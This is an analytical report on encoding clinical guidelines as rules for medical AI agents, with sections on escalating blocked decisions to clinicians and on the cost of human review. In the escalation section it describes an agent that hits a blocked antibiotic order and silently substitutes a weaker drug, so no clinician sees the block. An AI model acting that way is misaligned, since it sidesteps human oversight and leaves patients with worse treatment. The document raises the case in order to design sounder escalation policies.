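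Even the absolute contraindications on drug labels vary by country. For the same drugs, German labels list 11.7 on average, British labels 9.0 and American labels 4.6. This is partly because European regulators accept strong theoretical grounds for a contraindication, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts only known hazards. If hospitals turned their national labels into hard constraints, a German hospital would enforce more than twice as many as an American one for these drugs.

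Many gaps in written instructions close as soon as someone asks the author. Yu, Pacheco and colleagues (2022), in *Under-specification as the source of ambiguity and vagueness*, studied instructions for finding patients with a particular condition in hospital records, which programmers at other hospitals then had to code. They separate three faults:

- **Under-specification** is a lack of detail. It often causes the other two.
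- **Ambiguity** means that a statement has several legitimate readings. "Patients aged 40 or older" leaves open the date on which they must be 40.
- **Vagueness** means that a term has fuzzy boundaries, as "tall" and "young" do.

Yu and colleagues counted 304 gaps in the 253 comments that asked for clarification. Programmers asked, for example, which of several dates counted, or whether "bilirubin" meant the total or only one form of it. Only one gap concerned a qualitative word, such as "severe", that needed a number. This suggests that most of the trouble in turning clinical text into code comes from ordinary missing detail. But the count probably understates vagueness because, as Yu and colleagues warn, a programmer who decides alone what "severe" means never posts a question.

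### Vague terms, and how guideline writers test for them

A patient whose stomach ulcer healed two years ago may now need a blood thinner. The label forbids the drug in any condition "considered a significant risk factor for major bleeding", the kind of phrase that Then and colleagues rated as unclear. Two careful doctors could disagree about whether the healed ulcer qualifies. Replacing the phrase with "an ulcer in the past six months" would give a program a rule it could check, but that rule would treat a tiny ulcer five months ago as more dangerous than a large one seven months ago.

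*The GuideLine Implementability Appraisal (GLIA)* (Shiffman, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) sets out 31 questions that guideline developers can use to find obstacles in a guideline before anyone tries to use it. The most heavily weighted questions are about whether a recommendation is decidable, meaning that a reader can tell when it applies, and executable, meaning that a reader can tell what to do. If a recommendation fails on either, hospitals will put different policies into practice while believing that they follow the same one.

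Shiffman and colleagues applied the tool to a draft guideline on fluid behind the eardrum in children. The draft called for clinicians to record certain findings at the "initial assessment". For a child with repeated visits, it was unclear which visit this meant, and a later passage called for the findings at every visit. The developers changed the wording to "at each assessment" in the published version and also clarified "when necessary" and "individualized management". All of these were drafting faults, and fixing them did not reduce clinical judgement.

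A recommendation can be computable without making clear when it applies. *Improving the adaptability of WHO evidence-informed guidelines for nutrition actions* reports GLIA ratings for eight recommendations. Seven met the standard for computability, which covers, for example, whether the data needed to trigger the advice are available. Three failed on decidability, which concerns whether it is clear when to follow the advice, and two of those three had met the computability standard. A hospital could have coded those two, but the programmer would have had to choose when they applied.

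Guideline writers are sometimes vague on purpose. Codish and Shiffman proposed a model in 2005 that, in Yu and colleagues' summary, classifies an unclear recommendation by the type of linguistic fault, whether the writers intended it, and which part of the recommendation it affects. A panel may write "infrequent" because no study has established a frequency. *The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)* (Gupta and Kastner, 2021) uses that word as an example, from advice on how often some people with type 2 diabetes should test their blood sugar. It replaces the word with "once- or twice-weekly" and adds a note that the number comes from consensus because the evidence was insufficient. The number is easier to code than the note, and if a programmer leaves the note out, the system will enforce a consensus figure as strictly as a rule based on a proven hazard.

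Rules for AI agents are also often vague. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 49 had no stated policy and 19 had only broad goals that left words like "private" or "necessary" undefined.

### Five more kinds of difficult decision

Even a clearly worded rule can have exceptions that its author could not have listed. *From Guardrails to Compilers* (Zheng, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which proposes software to check every step of a clinical agent's work, uses a cancer rule as its model of a near-deterministic rule. Cetuximab, an antibody that blocks a growth signal called EGFR, should not be given to patients with metastatic colorectal cancer whose tumour has an activating KRAS mutation. That rule was sound for years. But in June 2024 the FDA approved cetuximab together with a newer drug, adagrasib, for previously treated patients with one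 particular KRAS mutation, G12C. A program that blocks anti-EGFR drugs for every patient with a KRAS mutation would now block an approved treatment. Nobody writing the rule in 2015 could have included this exception, because the treatment did not exist.

In a patient with several diseases, two good guidelines can conflict. Suppose a woman with severe heart failure develops sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and her blood pressure drops. Sepsis guidance calls for a large volume of intravenous fluid, while heart failure guidance aims to keep fluid out of her lungs. Each guideline is based mostly on studies of patients with only one of the two conditions, so neither settles how much fluid she should get. A program could rank one guideline above the other, but the right ranking depends on how weak her heart is and how low her blood pressure has fallen.

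A decision can also depend on the patient's wishes. Zheng and colleagues class a refusal of transfusion as a hard constraint, so an agent may not propose a plan that depends on transfusion for someone who has declined it. An agent should indeed never weigh a refusal against the benefits of treatment, but it can enforce the refusal only once somebody has established what it is. Some Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse red cells accept albumin or clotting factors. A refusal from three years ago may no longer stand. If the patient is feverish and confused, a clinician has to assess capacity, which usually means asking whether the patient can understand the choice, appreciate what it means for them, reason about it and express a decision. Capacity can return within hours, and a patient may have it for a blood test but lack it for an operation.

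Even a precise rule may not settle a case when facts are missing. Suppose an unconscious man needs a scan with contrast dye, and the allergy field in his record is empty. He may have no allergies, or nobody may have asked. The system needs a person to phone his sister and find out. If she doesn't answer, someone must use judgement to decide whether to scan him anyway. Programmers also have to deal with missing facts. In about a quarter of the disease definitions whose gaps Yu and colleagues tallied, the programmers writing the code had to ask what to do when data were unavailable.

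Finally, following the letter of a rule can defeat its purpose. Before surgery, a hospital tells patients to take nothing by mouth after midnight, so that their stomachs are empty and they don't inhale vomit under anaesthesia. Suppose a patient with epilepsy is due an anti-seizure tablet at six in the morning. The instruction clearly covers the tablet and the record contains all the facts, so a program that enforced the instruction literally would withhold it. But swallowing the tablet with a sip of water adds almost nothing to the risk of inhaling vomit, while missing the dose may bring on a seizure on the day of the operation.

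The blocked antibiotic involves all six difficulties to some degree:

| Difficulty | How it comes up in the warfarin case |
| --- | --- |
| Vague term | Whether this patient's bleeding risk is "acceptable" |
| Unlisted exception | The rule's author had common infections in mind, where other drugs work as well |
| Conflicting guidance | Treatment guidance puts the antibiotic first, and the interaction rule forbids it |
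| Patient's values | A patient who once nearly died of a bleed may prefer a second-choice drug |
| Missing facts | The record may not show whether the patient can get to a laboratory every few days |
| Letter against purpose | A rule meant to prevent serious harm could cause it by delaying treatment |

The unlisted exception and the conflict stop the order. A physician then reviews it and uses the others to decide whether it should go through.

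### Why nobody can write the complete rule in advance

Legal philosophers have argued about this problem since at least the 1950s, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart argued that every general term has plain cases, where people agree, and borderline cases, where someone has to choose. He called this property open texture. Rules for interpreting a rule don't remove it, because they also contain general terms.

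Hart gives two reasons why better definitions would not be enough either. Rule makers don't know every combination of facts that will arise, and they haven't settled what they want in cases they never considered. The committee that wrote the warfarin rule wanted to prevent bleeding, but it had not decided how much bleeding risk to accept to cure a pneumonia that can kill. Even a better program could not find that answer in the rule. A person has to choose when the case arises, and the choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

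Fixing the meaning of every term in advance gives certainty, but in Hart's view it means deciding future cases "in the dark". Programmers have less freedom than judges because a judge can read "vehicle" broadly in one case and narrowly in the next, while a predicate in Cedar, the rule language from the previous section, has one definition each time it runs.

Lon Fuller objected that the trouble goes beyond borderline cases. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working World War II truck in a park as a memorial, and asked whether this would be a plain or a doubtful case under a ban on vehicles. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but a ban meant to keep the park quiet and safe has little to do with it. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller concluded that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome alone. That seems too strong for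 drug orders, most of which nobody needs to interpret. But the epilepsy tablet is the same sort of case as the truck, and vagueness checkers miss such cases because no word in the rule looks vague.

Hart argued that some firm rules can work. People can make one against killing because killing outweighs almost everything else about a situation, and the exceptions are few and easy to describe. Hospitals can apply the same test to hard constraints. Vincristine, a chemotherapy drug given into a vein, is nearly always fatal if injected into the spinal fluid. No fact about the patient would make that injection right, so a hospital can block it without exception. Warfarin interactions fail the test because the severity of the infection, the alternatives and the chance to monitor the patient can all outweigh them.

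Zheng and colleagues classify a drug interaction with warfarin as a hard constraint, which the software should stop anyone from breaking. Under their scheme, it should block a physician from giving this patient the standard treatment. Their distinction between hard contraindications and soft norms is useful, and they want every override of a soft norm to carry a reason and a signature, but the warfarin rule belongs with the soft norms.

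*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice to write a detailed rule as a question of cost. A rule, such as a speed limit, gets its content before people act, whereas a standard, such as "drive safely", gets its content afterwards, when someone judges what a person did. Rules usually cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation recurs often. Prescribers very often see patients on warfarin who need a common antibiotic, so a hospital should write a rule for that combination. Patients on warfarin who have Pneumocystis pneumonia are rare enough that paying a physician to think about each case may cost less than having a committee try to foresee them all.

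Kaplow also separates when a law's content is fixed from how complicated the law is. A rule with forty exceptions is still a rule, because someone fixed its content in advance. A richer rule language allows more complicated rules, but it doesn't help with a decision that nobody can sensibly make until the patient is there.

### Defaults and exceptions in logic

Logicians have studied how to write a rule that holds until something defeats it. *Defeasible Reasoning* (Koons, 2025) defines reasoning as defeasible when the argument is rationally compelling but its premises could be true and its conclusion false. In the usual example, someone told only that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then drops that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Ordinary deductive logic does not allow this, because a valid argument stays valid when premises are added.

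According to Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, philosophers of knowledge took the term "defeasible" from Hart in the 1950s, and AI researchers rediscovered the idea around 1980 without knowing of that work.

One of the systems from that time, default logic, writes a default as a fraction. In the warfarin case, with $p$ for the patient and $a$ for the antibiotic order, it looks like this:

$$\frac{\text{warfarin}(p) \wedge \text{order}(a,p) \;:\; \text{block}(a)}{\text{block}(a)}$$

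The part before the colon is what must be true: the patient takes warfarin and the order is for that patient. The part after the colon is what must be consistent with everything else known. If both conditions hold, the program draws the conclusion below the line and blocks the order. An exception is then an ordinary rule:

$$\text{pneumocystis}(p) \wedge \text{order}(a,p) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{block}(a)$$

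By default, the program blocks the order if the record has no diagnosis of Pneumocystis. Once the diagnosis is recorded, blocking the order contradicts what is known, so the default no longer applies. Antoniou gives a legal example with the same structure. German law usually requires expelling foreigners who have committed a crime, but not if they are political refugees.

This is a real improvement for anyone maintaining rules, because exceptions can go in separately while the default stays as it was. But the exception above is absolute, and it should not be, since a recent stomach bleed could defeat it. To allow for that, the author can turn the exception into a default too:

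$$\frac{\text{pneumocystis}(p) \wedge \text{order}(a,p) \;:\; \neg\,\text{block}(a)}{\neg\,\text{block}(a)}$$

For a patient who takes warfarin and has Pneumocystis pneumonia, the two defaults conflict. If the program applies the warfarin default first, it blocks the order and can no longer apply the pneumonia default. If it applies the pneumonia default first, it allows the order. Each set of conclusions is internally consistent, and basic default logic has no way to choose between them. An author can add priorities, but then someone has to answer the original clinical question of which default should apply to which patients.

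Defaults also determine how a program treats missing facts. Antoniou notes that they can express the closed-world assumption, under which missing facts count as false. FORGE also makes this assumption, which is reasonable for a list of flights but risky for a list of allergies, because an unrecorded allergy would be treated as absent.

### Would an exception for Pneumocystis settle the case?

A fixed rule with an exception would work for a patient with confirmed pneumonia, as long as the exception also has conditions for recent bleeding and INR tests. But small changes to the case make it difficult to write a fixed rule again.

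Doctors often start treating Pneumocystis before they have confirmed it, because confirmation may require a sample from deep in the lungs and a very ill patient can't wait. A rule that exempts only confirmed cases would therefore block trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole when delay is most dangerous. Exempting suspected cases would depend on a clinician's suspicion, so the program would be checking whether a clinician had made a judgement. Either exemption would also leave out other infections. The drug is a mainstay of treatment for Nocardia, a bacterium that can spread to the brain, and for Stenotrophomonas, which resists many antibiotics. After adding those, the committee would still have to consider the lower dose used to prevent Pneumocystis.

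The reason a patient takes warfarin also matters. A patient with a mechanical heart valve may have a stroke if the INR falls too low, so cutting the warfarin dose in advance is also risky. A doctor may be able to stop warfarin for three weeks in a patient who had one clot in the leg years ago. Each of these facts could become a predicate, but together they would produce a rule with dozens of untested branches, most of which would apply to almost nobody. The hospital should probably write the common exceptions into the rule and let clinicians override the block in other cases.

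### How opioid dose thresholds became limits

Guideline writers often include the judgement needed to apply a rule, but others then leave it out. UpToDate's *Overview of clinical practice guidelines* explains that health plans and administrators may turn recommendations into performance measures and link payment to them. Something similar happened to American advice on opioids.

In March 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a voluntary guideline for primary care clinicians prescribing opioids to adults with chronic pain. It excluded cancer treatment, palliative care and end-of-life care. It gave doses in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), which put different opioids on one scale. The CDC advised clinicians to reassess benefits and risks before raising a dose to 50 MME a day or more, and to avoid raising it to 90 or more, or "carefully justify" doing so. Ninety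 MME is about 60 mg of oxycodone.

Pharmacies, insurers and government bodies adopted the number in that advice much more widely than the judgement that accompanied it. In 2018 Walmart announced that its pharmacies would limit first opioid prescriptions for acute pain to seven days and 50 MME a day. From 2019, Medicare drug plans had to alert the pharmacist when a patient's total reached 90 MME, and the pharmacist would then usually contact the prescriber. Plans could also set a hard stop at 200 MME or more. Insurers and state authorities adopted limits of their own. Some of these had exemptions, such as for cancer pain, but exempting a diagnosis gives clinicians less discretion than allowing them to justify a dose.

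The CDC's wording about 90 MME also concerned raising a dose, not cutting the dose of someone who had taken 120 MME for ten years. Many such patients nevertheless had their doses reduced quickly or lost their prescriptions. In April 2019 the FDA warned that stopping opioids suddenly in people who were physically dependent on them had led to withdrawal, uncontrolled pain, psychological distress and suicide. Later that month Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, who had written the guideline, objected in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to its use to justify rigid dose limits and abrupt tapers.

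In November 2022 the CDC published a revision that removed the dose thresholds from the recommendations. It kept a discussion of 50 MME in the supporting text, explaining that benefits tend to level off above that dose while risks keep rising. It advised against abrupt stops and rapid reductions from high doses unless there were signs of a life-threatening problem, such as an impending overdose. It also said that nobody, including health systems, pharmacies, insurers and governments, should apply the recommendations as inflexible standards.

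The guideline was not the only cause of these cuts. Opioid prescribing in the United States had been falling for several years before 2016, and doctors had other reasons to be cautious, including the fear of losing their licences. Some limits probably also prevented dangerous increases. Still, the conversion from guideline to rule went wrong because a pharmacy computer can add up morphine equivalents but can't tell a careful justification from a poor one, so the people who built the limits based them on the total alone. The CDC revised its guideline in 2022, but it had no power to repeal a state law or rewrite an insurer's software.

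### How the sepsis fluid rule gained its exceptions

The American quality measure for sepsis had a similar problem and ended up with a better design. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) introduced the measure, known as SEP-1, in October 2015. Hospitals report whether they completed a set of steps on time, including a lactate test, blood cultures before antibiotics, and the antibiotics. For patients with septic shock or certain signs of it, such as low blood pressure or a very high lactate, they also had to give 30 mL of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours, or 2.4 litres for an 80 kg patient. A case fails if the hospital misses any required step.

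The number came from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international guideline group that had recommended at least that much fluid. The early versions of SEP-1 made no allowance for heart failure or kidney failure. A doctor who gave the woman with the weak heart one litre, watched her breathing and then stopped would fail the measure, whatever the doctor wrote in the notes, while one who gave her the full volume could pass even if she ended up on a ventilator.

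CMS changed the requirement in stages. It first let hospitals calculate the volume from ideal body weight for patients with obesity. It then accepted smaller volumes for narrow groups, such as patients with advanced heart failure or advanced kidney disease, if a clinician had documented that the full amount would be harmful. Later it removed the restriction to those groups, so clinicians may now order less than 30 mL/kg for any patient if they record the volume and the reason together. The manual gives examples of reasons, including concern about fluid overload and blood pressure that has already responded to a smaller volume, but allows others.

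The evidence for the 30 mL/kg figure had come to look weaker, and in 2021 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign downgraded its recommendation from strong to weak. A hospital that had coded the earlier version as a hard constraint would have been enforcing a rule that the Campaign now recommended less firmly.

The present design works because the person checking the chart only confirms that a volume and a reason are recorded, and no longer has to evaluate the medical decision, which is left to the clinician at the bedside. Its weakness is that "concern for fluid overload" passes whether or not the concern was sensible. Zheng and colleagues place the whole three-hour bundle, including fluids, among the near-deterministic rules that software should compile. The lactate test and the cultures probably belong there, since they carry little risk for almost anyone, but the fluid volume needed an open-ended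 exception.

### The case against leaving it to judgement

People who favour fixed rules reasonably object that clinicians' judgement is inconsistent. If a policy ends in "if clinically appropriate", one patient can get the treatment while a similar patient doesn't, because a different doctor was on duty, and neither has any way of knowing. A rule applies equally to both, and if it is wrong, someone can find the error and correct it for everybody. Hart also took the need for certainty seriously, and thought every legal system has to trade it off against the need to leave some questions open.

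Vague wording appears to contribute to the problem. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* summarises a study in which Dutch general practitioners followed clear recommendations 67% of the time and vague ones 35% of the time. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the clear recommendations may have covered simpler problems, and following a recommendation is not the same as treating a patient well. The same review describes a better experiment, which used written cases of back pain and measured whether clinicians' decisions were right, though only for nerve and muscle tests. Clinicians who received specific guidelines ordered more of the appropriate tests and fewer inappropriate ones than those who received vague guidelines.

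Precise wording helps less when the evidence is weak. *Evidence-informed language*, a survey of medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries, found that some common ways of summarising a recommendation were associated with intentions to treat too many or too few patients. This adds to earlier findings that wording alone won't solve the problem, partly because guideline writers disagree about how often readers should act on a given phrase. The paper suggests describing the kind of patient who is most likely to benefit, which gives clinicians something concrete to compare with their own patient without implying that a cut-off exists.

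The argument for consistency is strongest in common decisions with good evidence, where most variation is error. It is weaker for the patients in this section, because a consistently applied rule can repeatedly harm them. The first version of SEP-1, for example, set the same 30 mL/kg fluid target for patients with heart failure as for everyone else, which was hardly fair even though it was equal treatment.

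A hospital can also reduce variation without removing judgement by asking a narrower question. If the instruction is "use this antibiotic if appropriate", physicians may each weigh different things. The hospital could instead ask each physician who wants to give the antibiotic with warfarin to record why the alternatives are worse, what will happen to the warfarin dose and when the next INR test is due. Two physicians might still reach different decisions about the same patient, but both would have considered the bleeding risk, and a colleague could see where they disagreed.

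## How a system decides which cases go to a clinician

Blocking the antibiotic order doesn't by itself send the case to a physician for review. An agent that gets an error message can try another order. If it picks a second-choice drug for the pneumonia, that order may pass every rule, and the patient gets weaker treatment without any clinician learning of the block. So a hospital needs rules for when to escalate a case to a clinician, as well as rules about drugs.

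### What can trigger escalation

Six conditions can reasonably send a case to a clinician, and each has its own weakness.

| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rule fires | The interaction rule blocks the antibiotic | Most blocks are correct and need no physician |
| Two rules conflict | The interaction rule forbids the drug that the treatment guideline puts first | Software notices only if it holds both rules |
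| A needed fact is missing | The record has no medication list | A nurse or the patient may be able to supply it faster |
| A red-flag symptom appears | The patient reports chest pain | The agent has to ask about it first |
| The model's confidence is low | The agent can't tell which pneumonia this is | A confident model can be wrong |
| The action is irreversible or very risky | The agent proposes stopping a transplant patient's immunosuppressive drugs | The agent may almost always be right, so reviewers stop looking closely |

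Escalating every block would waste a lot of clinicians' time. If the patient on warfarin has a bladder infection, the agent should accept the block and choose another antibiotic. A program can tell this case from the pneumonia case by checking whether the blocked drug is the first choice for the recorded diagnosis. If it is, the interaction rule conflicts with the treatment guideline, and the case should go to a physician.

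*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes control software that handles conflicts similarly. When two components disagree, the software sends the case for reconciliation or review instead of averaging their outputs. Averaging would not work for the antibiotic, because half a dose would satisfy neither the rule nor the guideline. An unregistered input stops the process. The paper offers a specification, with osteoporosis care as the example, but does not present a working system.

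A system that is missing a fact may only need to ask someone for it, so a missing fact calls for a different response from a hard decision. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, examined how models choose between asking and deferring. They showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence on each of 50 synthetic patients, which gave 200 situations. The model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician, and it was not told how much evidence was still hidden.

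At least two of the three models (Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra) chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. When all the evidence had been revealed, Qwen still asked for more in half of the cases, while Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92%. Letting Qwen ask for more evidence prevented 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses it made when it could only diagnose or abstain, but it also prevented 43 of the 105 correct ones.

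Yang and Wu's test doesn't rank the models, because they ran GPT with its reasoning turned off and had no agreed right answer for when to ask or defer. But a hospital that leaves that choice to the model could get a different escalation policy each time it changes models. A program should check the facts that an action always requires, such as the medication list before a drug order.

Low confidence is hard to use as a signal for sending a case to a clinician. One common measure of confidence is how often a model's answers agree when it answers the same question several times, but a model can make the same mistake every time. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes a system that learns local prescribing patterns and scores its own confidence, so that specialists can review the visits it is unsure about. The researchers chose their confidence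 thresholds on held-out data to show how accuracy changes with the share of visits the system handles. They warn that a clinic would have to choose its threshold before using the system, recheck it as the mix of patients changes, and decide how to review the deferred visits.

Other triggers ignore confidence and depend on the action. Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, want a human to intervene whenever a decision crosses a preset clinical threshold, such as a high-risk treatment or an irreversible outcome. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, sort the work of a kidney-care agent into three tiers:

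- **The agent acts alone** when it monitors lab values, spots missing tests or drafts documentation.
- **A clinician confirms** when the agent proposes a guideline-based change of medication, a kidney consultation or further tests.
- **A clinician decides** whether to start or stop immunosuppressive drugs, or to change a dialysis prescription in a way that could affect the patient's circulation.

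The antibiotic order would probably need a clinician's confirmation under this scheme even if no rule had blocked it. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) also allows for agents that carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps without asking each time. Tiers are easy to explain and enforce, but they treat every case within a tier alike, so a medication change for a stable patient gets the same review as one for a patient who bled last week.

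### A triage policy with actual thresholds

Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, combines several triggers in one machine-readable file. A Policy Card lists what an agent may do, what it may not do, when it must escalate and what evidence it must log. One of the examples governs an assistant that takes patients' symptoms and suggests how urgently they need care. These are four of its rules:

| Action | Condition | Effect |
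| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggest a triage category | Vital signs present, risk below 0.6, confidence at least 0.8 and no red flag | Allow |
| Suggest a triage category | A red flag, or confidence below 0.8, or any vital sign missing, or chest pain at age 65 or over | Escalate |
| Issue a diagnosis | Always | Deny |
| Issue a prescription | Always | Deny |

A 40-year-old with a sore throat, complete vital signs, a risk score of 0.2 and a confidence score of 0.9 gets a suggestion straight away. If the confidence score drops to 0.75, or nobody has taken a temperature, the case goes to clinical staff. A 70-year-old with chest pain goes to clinical staff whatever the scores.

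Suppose the 40-year-old has a risk of 0.7, with everything else unchanged. The first rule doesn't apply because the risk is too high. The second has no condition on risk, so the higher risk doesn't trigger it, and the other two concern different actions. Mavračić wants the assistant to defer to humans in high-risk cases, but none of these four rules makes it do so. They are only a selection, and the complete card may include a rule that does. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on what the enforcement software does when no rule matches. It might allow the suggestion, giving a high-risk patient advice that no clinician had seen. A safer design escalates whenever no rule matches.

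The card also has a 12-hour exception for remote clinics, where a clinician may be hard to reach. Two people must approve it, and the log must include an approval identifier and a callback reference. The time limit is useful because temporary exceptions otherwise tend to become permanent. Requiring two people makes it harder for one busy staff member to switch off a safeguard, but could be difficult to arrange in a clinic with a single nurse on duty.

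Mavračić sets two targets for escalation. Clinicians should take over and review a case in a median of 15 minutes, and they should later judge 90% of escalations to have been warranted. The second target doesn't count patients the assistant should have escalated but didn't, so the easiest way to meet it is to escalate only the obvious cases.

To count missed cases, someone must decide which cases a clinician should have seen. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) uses a benchmark of 400 simulated episodes, built from 40 basic scenarios and labeled by a single author. Its accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with that author's policy rather than clinical correctness. The paper also notes that unnecessary escalations create real work, which any sensible threshold has to account for.

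### When is a review worth its cost?

A simple calculation helps to set the threshold. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent makes an error if it acts alone, and $q$ the chance that the final decision is wrong after a clinician has reviewed it. Let $L$ be the loss from an error and $c$ the cost of the review, including the delay. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is $pL$. If a clinician reviews the case, it is $qL + c$. The system should escalate when the first is larger:

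$$pL > qL + c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (p - q)L > c$$

The left side of the second inequality is the average harm that the review prevents. Take $L = 1000$, $q = 0.02$ and $c = 20$, in whatever unit the hospital uses to compare harm with staff time.

| | p = 0.05 | p = 0.03 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss if the agent acts alone | 50 | 30 |
| Expected loss from errors after review | 20 | 20 |
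| Cost of the review | 20 | 20 |
| Harm the review prevents, (p − q)L | 30 | 10 |
| Result | Escalate, which saves 10 | Let the agent act, which saves 10 |

The break-even point is $p = q + c/L = 0.04$. At that point the agent would have been right in 96 of every 100 cases it escalates, and the reviews are still worth doing. So if clinicians count an escalation as warranted only when the agent was wrong, a target of 90% warranted escalations is far too high for these numbers.

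The loss from an error matters as much as its probability. Suppose $p$ is 0.03 but an error would mean a loss of 10,000 because the action is irreversible. The review prevents 100 units of harm and itself imposes a loss of 20, so the case should go to a clinician even though the agent is more likely to be right than in the first column. A system that escalates on confidence alone would rank these two cases in the wrong order.

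When $p$ is below $q$, the left side is negative, and review makes the expected result worse even if it is free. This can happen if the agent is very accurate and tired reviewers change correct plans. A hospital might still require review because the law demands it or a patient wants a doctor to decide, but it could not justify it as a way to reduce errors. The hospital should also check whether the agent does badly for a particular group of patients. An agent could be more accurate than its reviewers on average but less accurate for pregnant patients, who should then still go to a clinician.

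Review also achieves nothing when $p$ equals $q$, as it would if automation bias led a clinician to sign everything the agent drafted.

When an order is blocked, the agent can't carry out its plan, so $p$ instead means the chance that the patient ends up with the wrong treatment if no clinician steps in. For the bladder infection $p is small, but for the Pneumocystis pneumonia both $p$ and $L$ are large. Delay is also harmful in the pneumonia case, so it should go directly to the physician on duty and not wait in a general queue.

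The test's weakness is that nobody knows $p$ for an individual patient, and that putting a number on the harm of a fatal bleed is as much a moral judgement as a measurement. The test is more useful for setting policy on a type of decision, because a hospital can estimate error rates from past cases and openly debate how large the losses are.

### Learning to defer when reviewers are scarce

Machine learning researchers call this problem "learning to defer", which means training a system either to answer or to hand the case to a human expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who trained the predictor and the rule for deferring together. Most systems in this field learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. Saketos and colleagues instead study a system that learns while it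 is in use and whose experts have a queue of cases.

Their best possible policy is a version of the cost test. The system defers when

$$c_e(1 - h) > M$$

Here $h$ is the model's accuracy at its current level of confidence, so $1 - h$ corresponds to $p$. The cost of an error, $c_e$, corresponds to $L$. The right side, $M$, is the cost of adding one more case to the queue, including the extra waiting it causes later. There is no $q$ because the experts in this model are always right.

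The waiting cost rises quickly. If experts finish at most one case per round, with probability $\mu$, and each waiting case costs $c_{\text{hold}}$ per round, the expected cost of clearing a queue of $b$ cases is

$$D(b) = \frac{c_{\text{hold}}\, b(b+1)}{2\mu}$$

Suppose each waiting case adds a penalty of 1 unit per round and the experts finish one case in half of the rounds. One more case then adds 2 units to the total penalty when the queue is empty and 20 when nine cases are already waiting. If waiting were the only drawback of review, the break-even $p$ in the earlier example would rise from 0.022 to 0.04 as the queue filled. The agent would act alone more often on a busy night, even though its abilities had not changed. That may be the best use of scarce reviewers, but a hospital should decide on it openly and set a limit, since patients would not expect their safeguards to depend on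 the length of a queue. A hospital can also rank waiting cases by the harm each review would prevent per minute of a clinician's time.

Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that the system gets feedback on whether the model was right only in the cases it defers. If, for example, the model happens to be right in the first five high-confidence cases, the system might stop deferring such cases and never detect that the model gets one in ten of them wrong. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far, which sends more cases to experts early on.

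The extra loss from having to learn the accuracies grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so the extra loss per case shrinks towards zero. In a simulation with 50,000 queries from a set of medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts kept up with the work but mattered a great deal when they fell behind.

The assumption that experts are always right is the main obstacle to using this approach in a hospital. It makes review look better than it is and would cause the system to learn a reviewer's mistakes as facts.

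### Letting a model interpret the policy

The approaches described so far all keep a substantial role for human reviewers. A rival proposal is to give a capable language model the policy in plain words, let it work out what the policy requires for each patient, and call a clinician only rarely. The model can read the radiology report that mentions the pneumonia, which the interaction rule ignores. It can also follow the purpose of a rule when applying it literally makes no sense, as with the epilepsy tablet before surgery. Where physicians are scarce, patients may otherwise face a long wait. The cost test supports the proposal wherever the model's error rate is low enough.

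*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether language models can carry out a guideline already written as explicit steps. The researchers gave a language model and a rule program the same structured facts about lung cancer patients, including the correct stage of the disease, and asked each to choose which of nine treatment scenarios applied. They then compared the choices with scenarios that a keyword program had extracted from clinicians' plans.

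| Who chose the scenario | Agreement, all cases | Agreement, metastatic cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 4.9% |
| Model with the guideline's own entry rules | 59.5% | 49.1% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| The same, with nine worked examples | 35.4% | 11.0% |
| Rule program | 79.9% | 86.8% |

Asking the model five times and combining the answers didn't help, and constraining its output without letting it reason first cut agreement to 12%. With step-by-step reasoning, the model found the right broad group of scenarios as often as the rule program did (94.2%), so most of its errors confused related scenarios, which in cancer care can still mean the wrong drug.

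The rule program's accuracy depended on the facts it was given. In a separate test that started from the patients' records, it matched the clinicians' scenario in 67% of cases when a model had extracted the facts into fixed fields and code had worked out the stage, but in 24.7% when it was given a free-text summary and a stage predicted by the model. Lu and colleagues therefore use the model to read the record and write the plan, while using code for the choices that the guideline defines.

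This is good evidence for running a written decision tree as code, but weaker evidence against the rival proposal. The three models in the study were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and the best current models would probably do much better. Lu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help write the rule code, which they then checked. The reference answers came from clinicians' plans, so some of the rule program's apparent errors may be cases where a clinician had good reason to depart from the guideline. The task also had no vague terms or conflicting policies, which are the main reason to have a model interpret policy.

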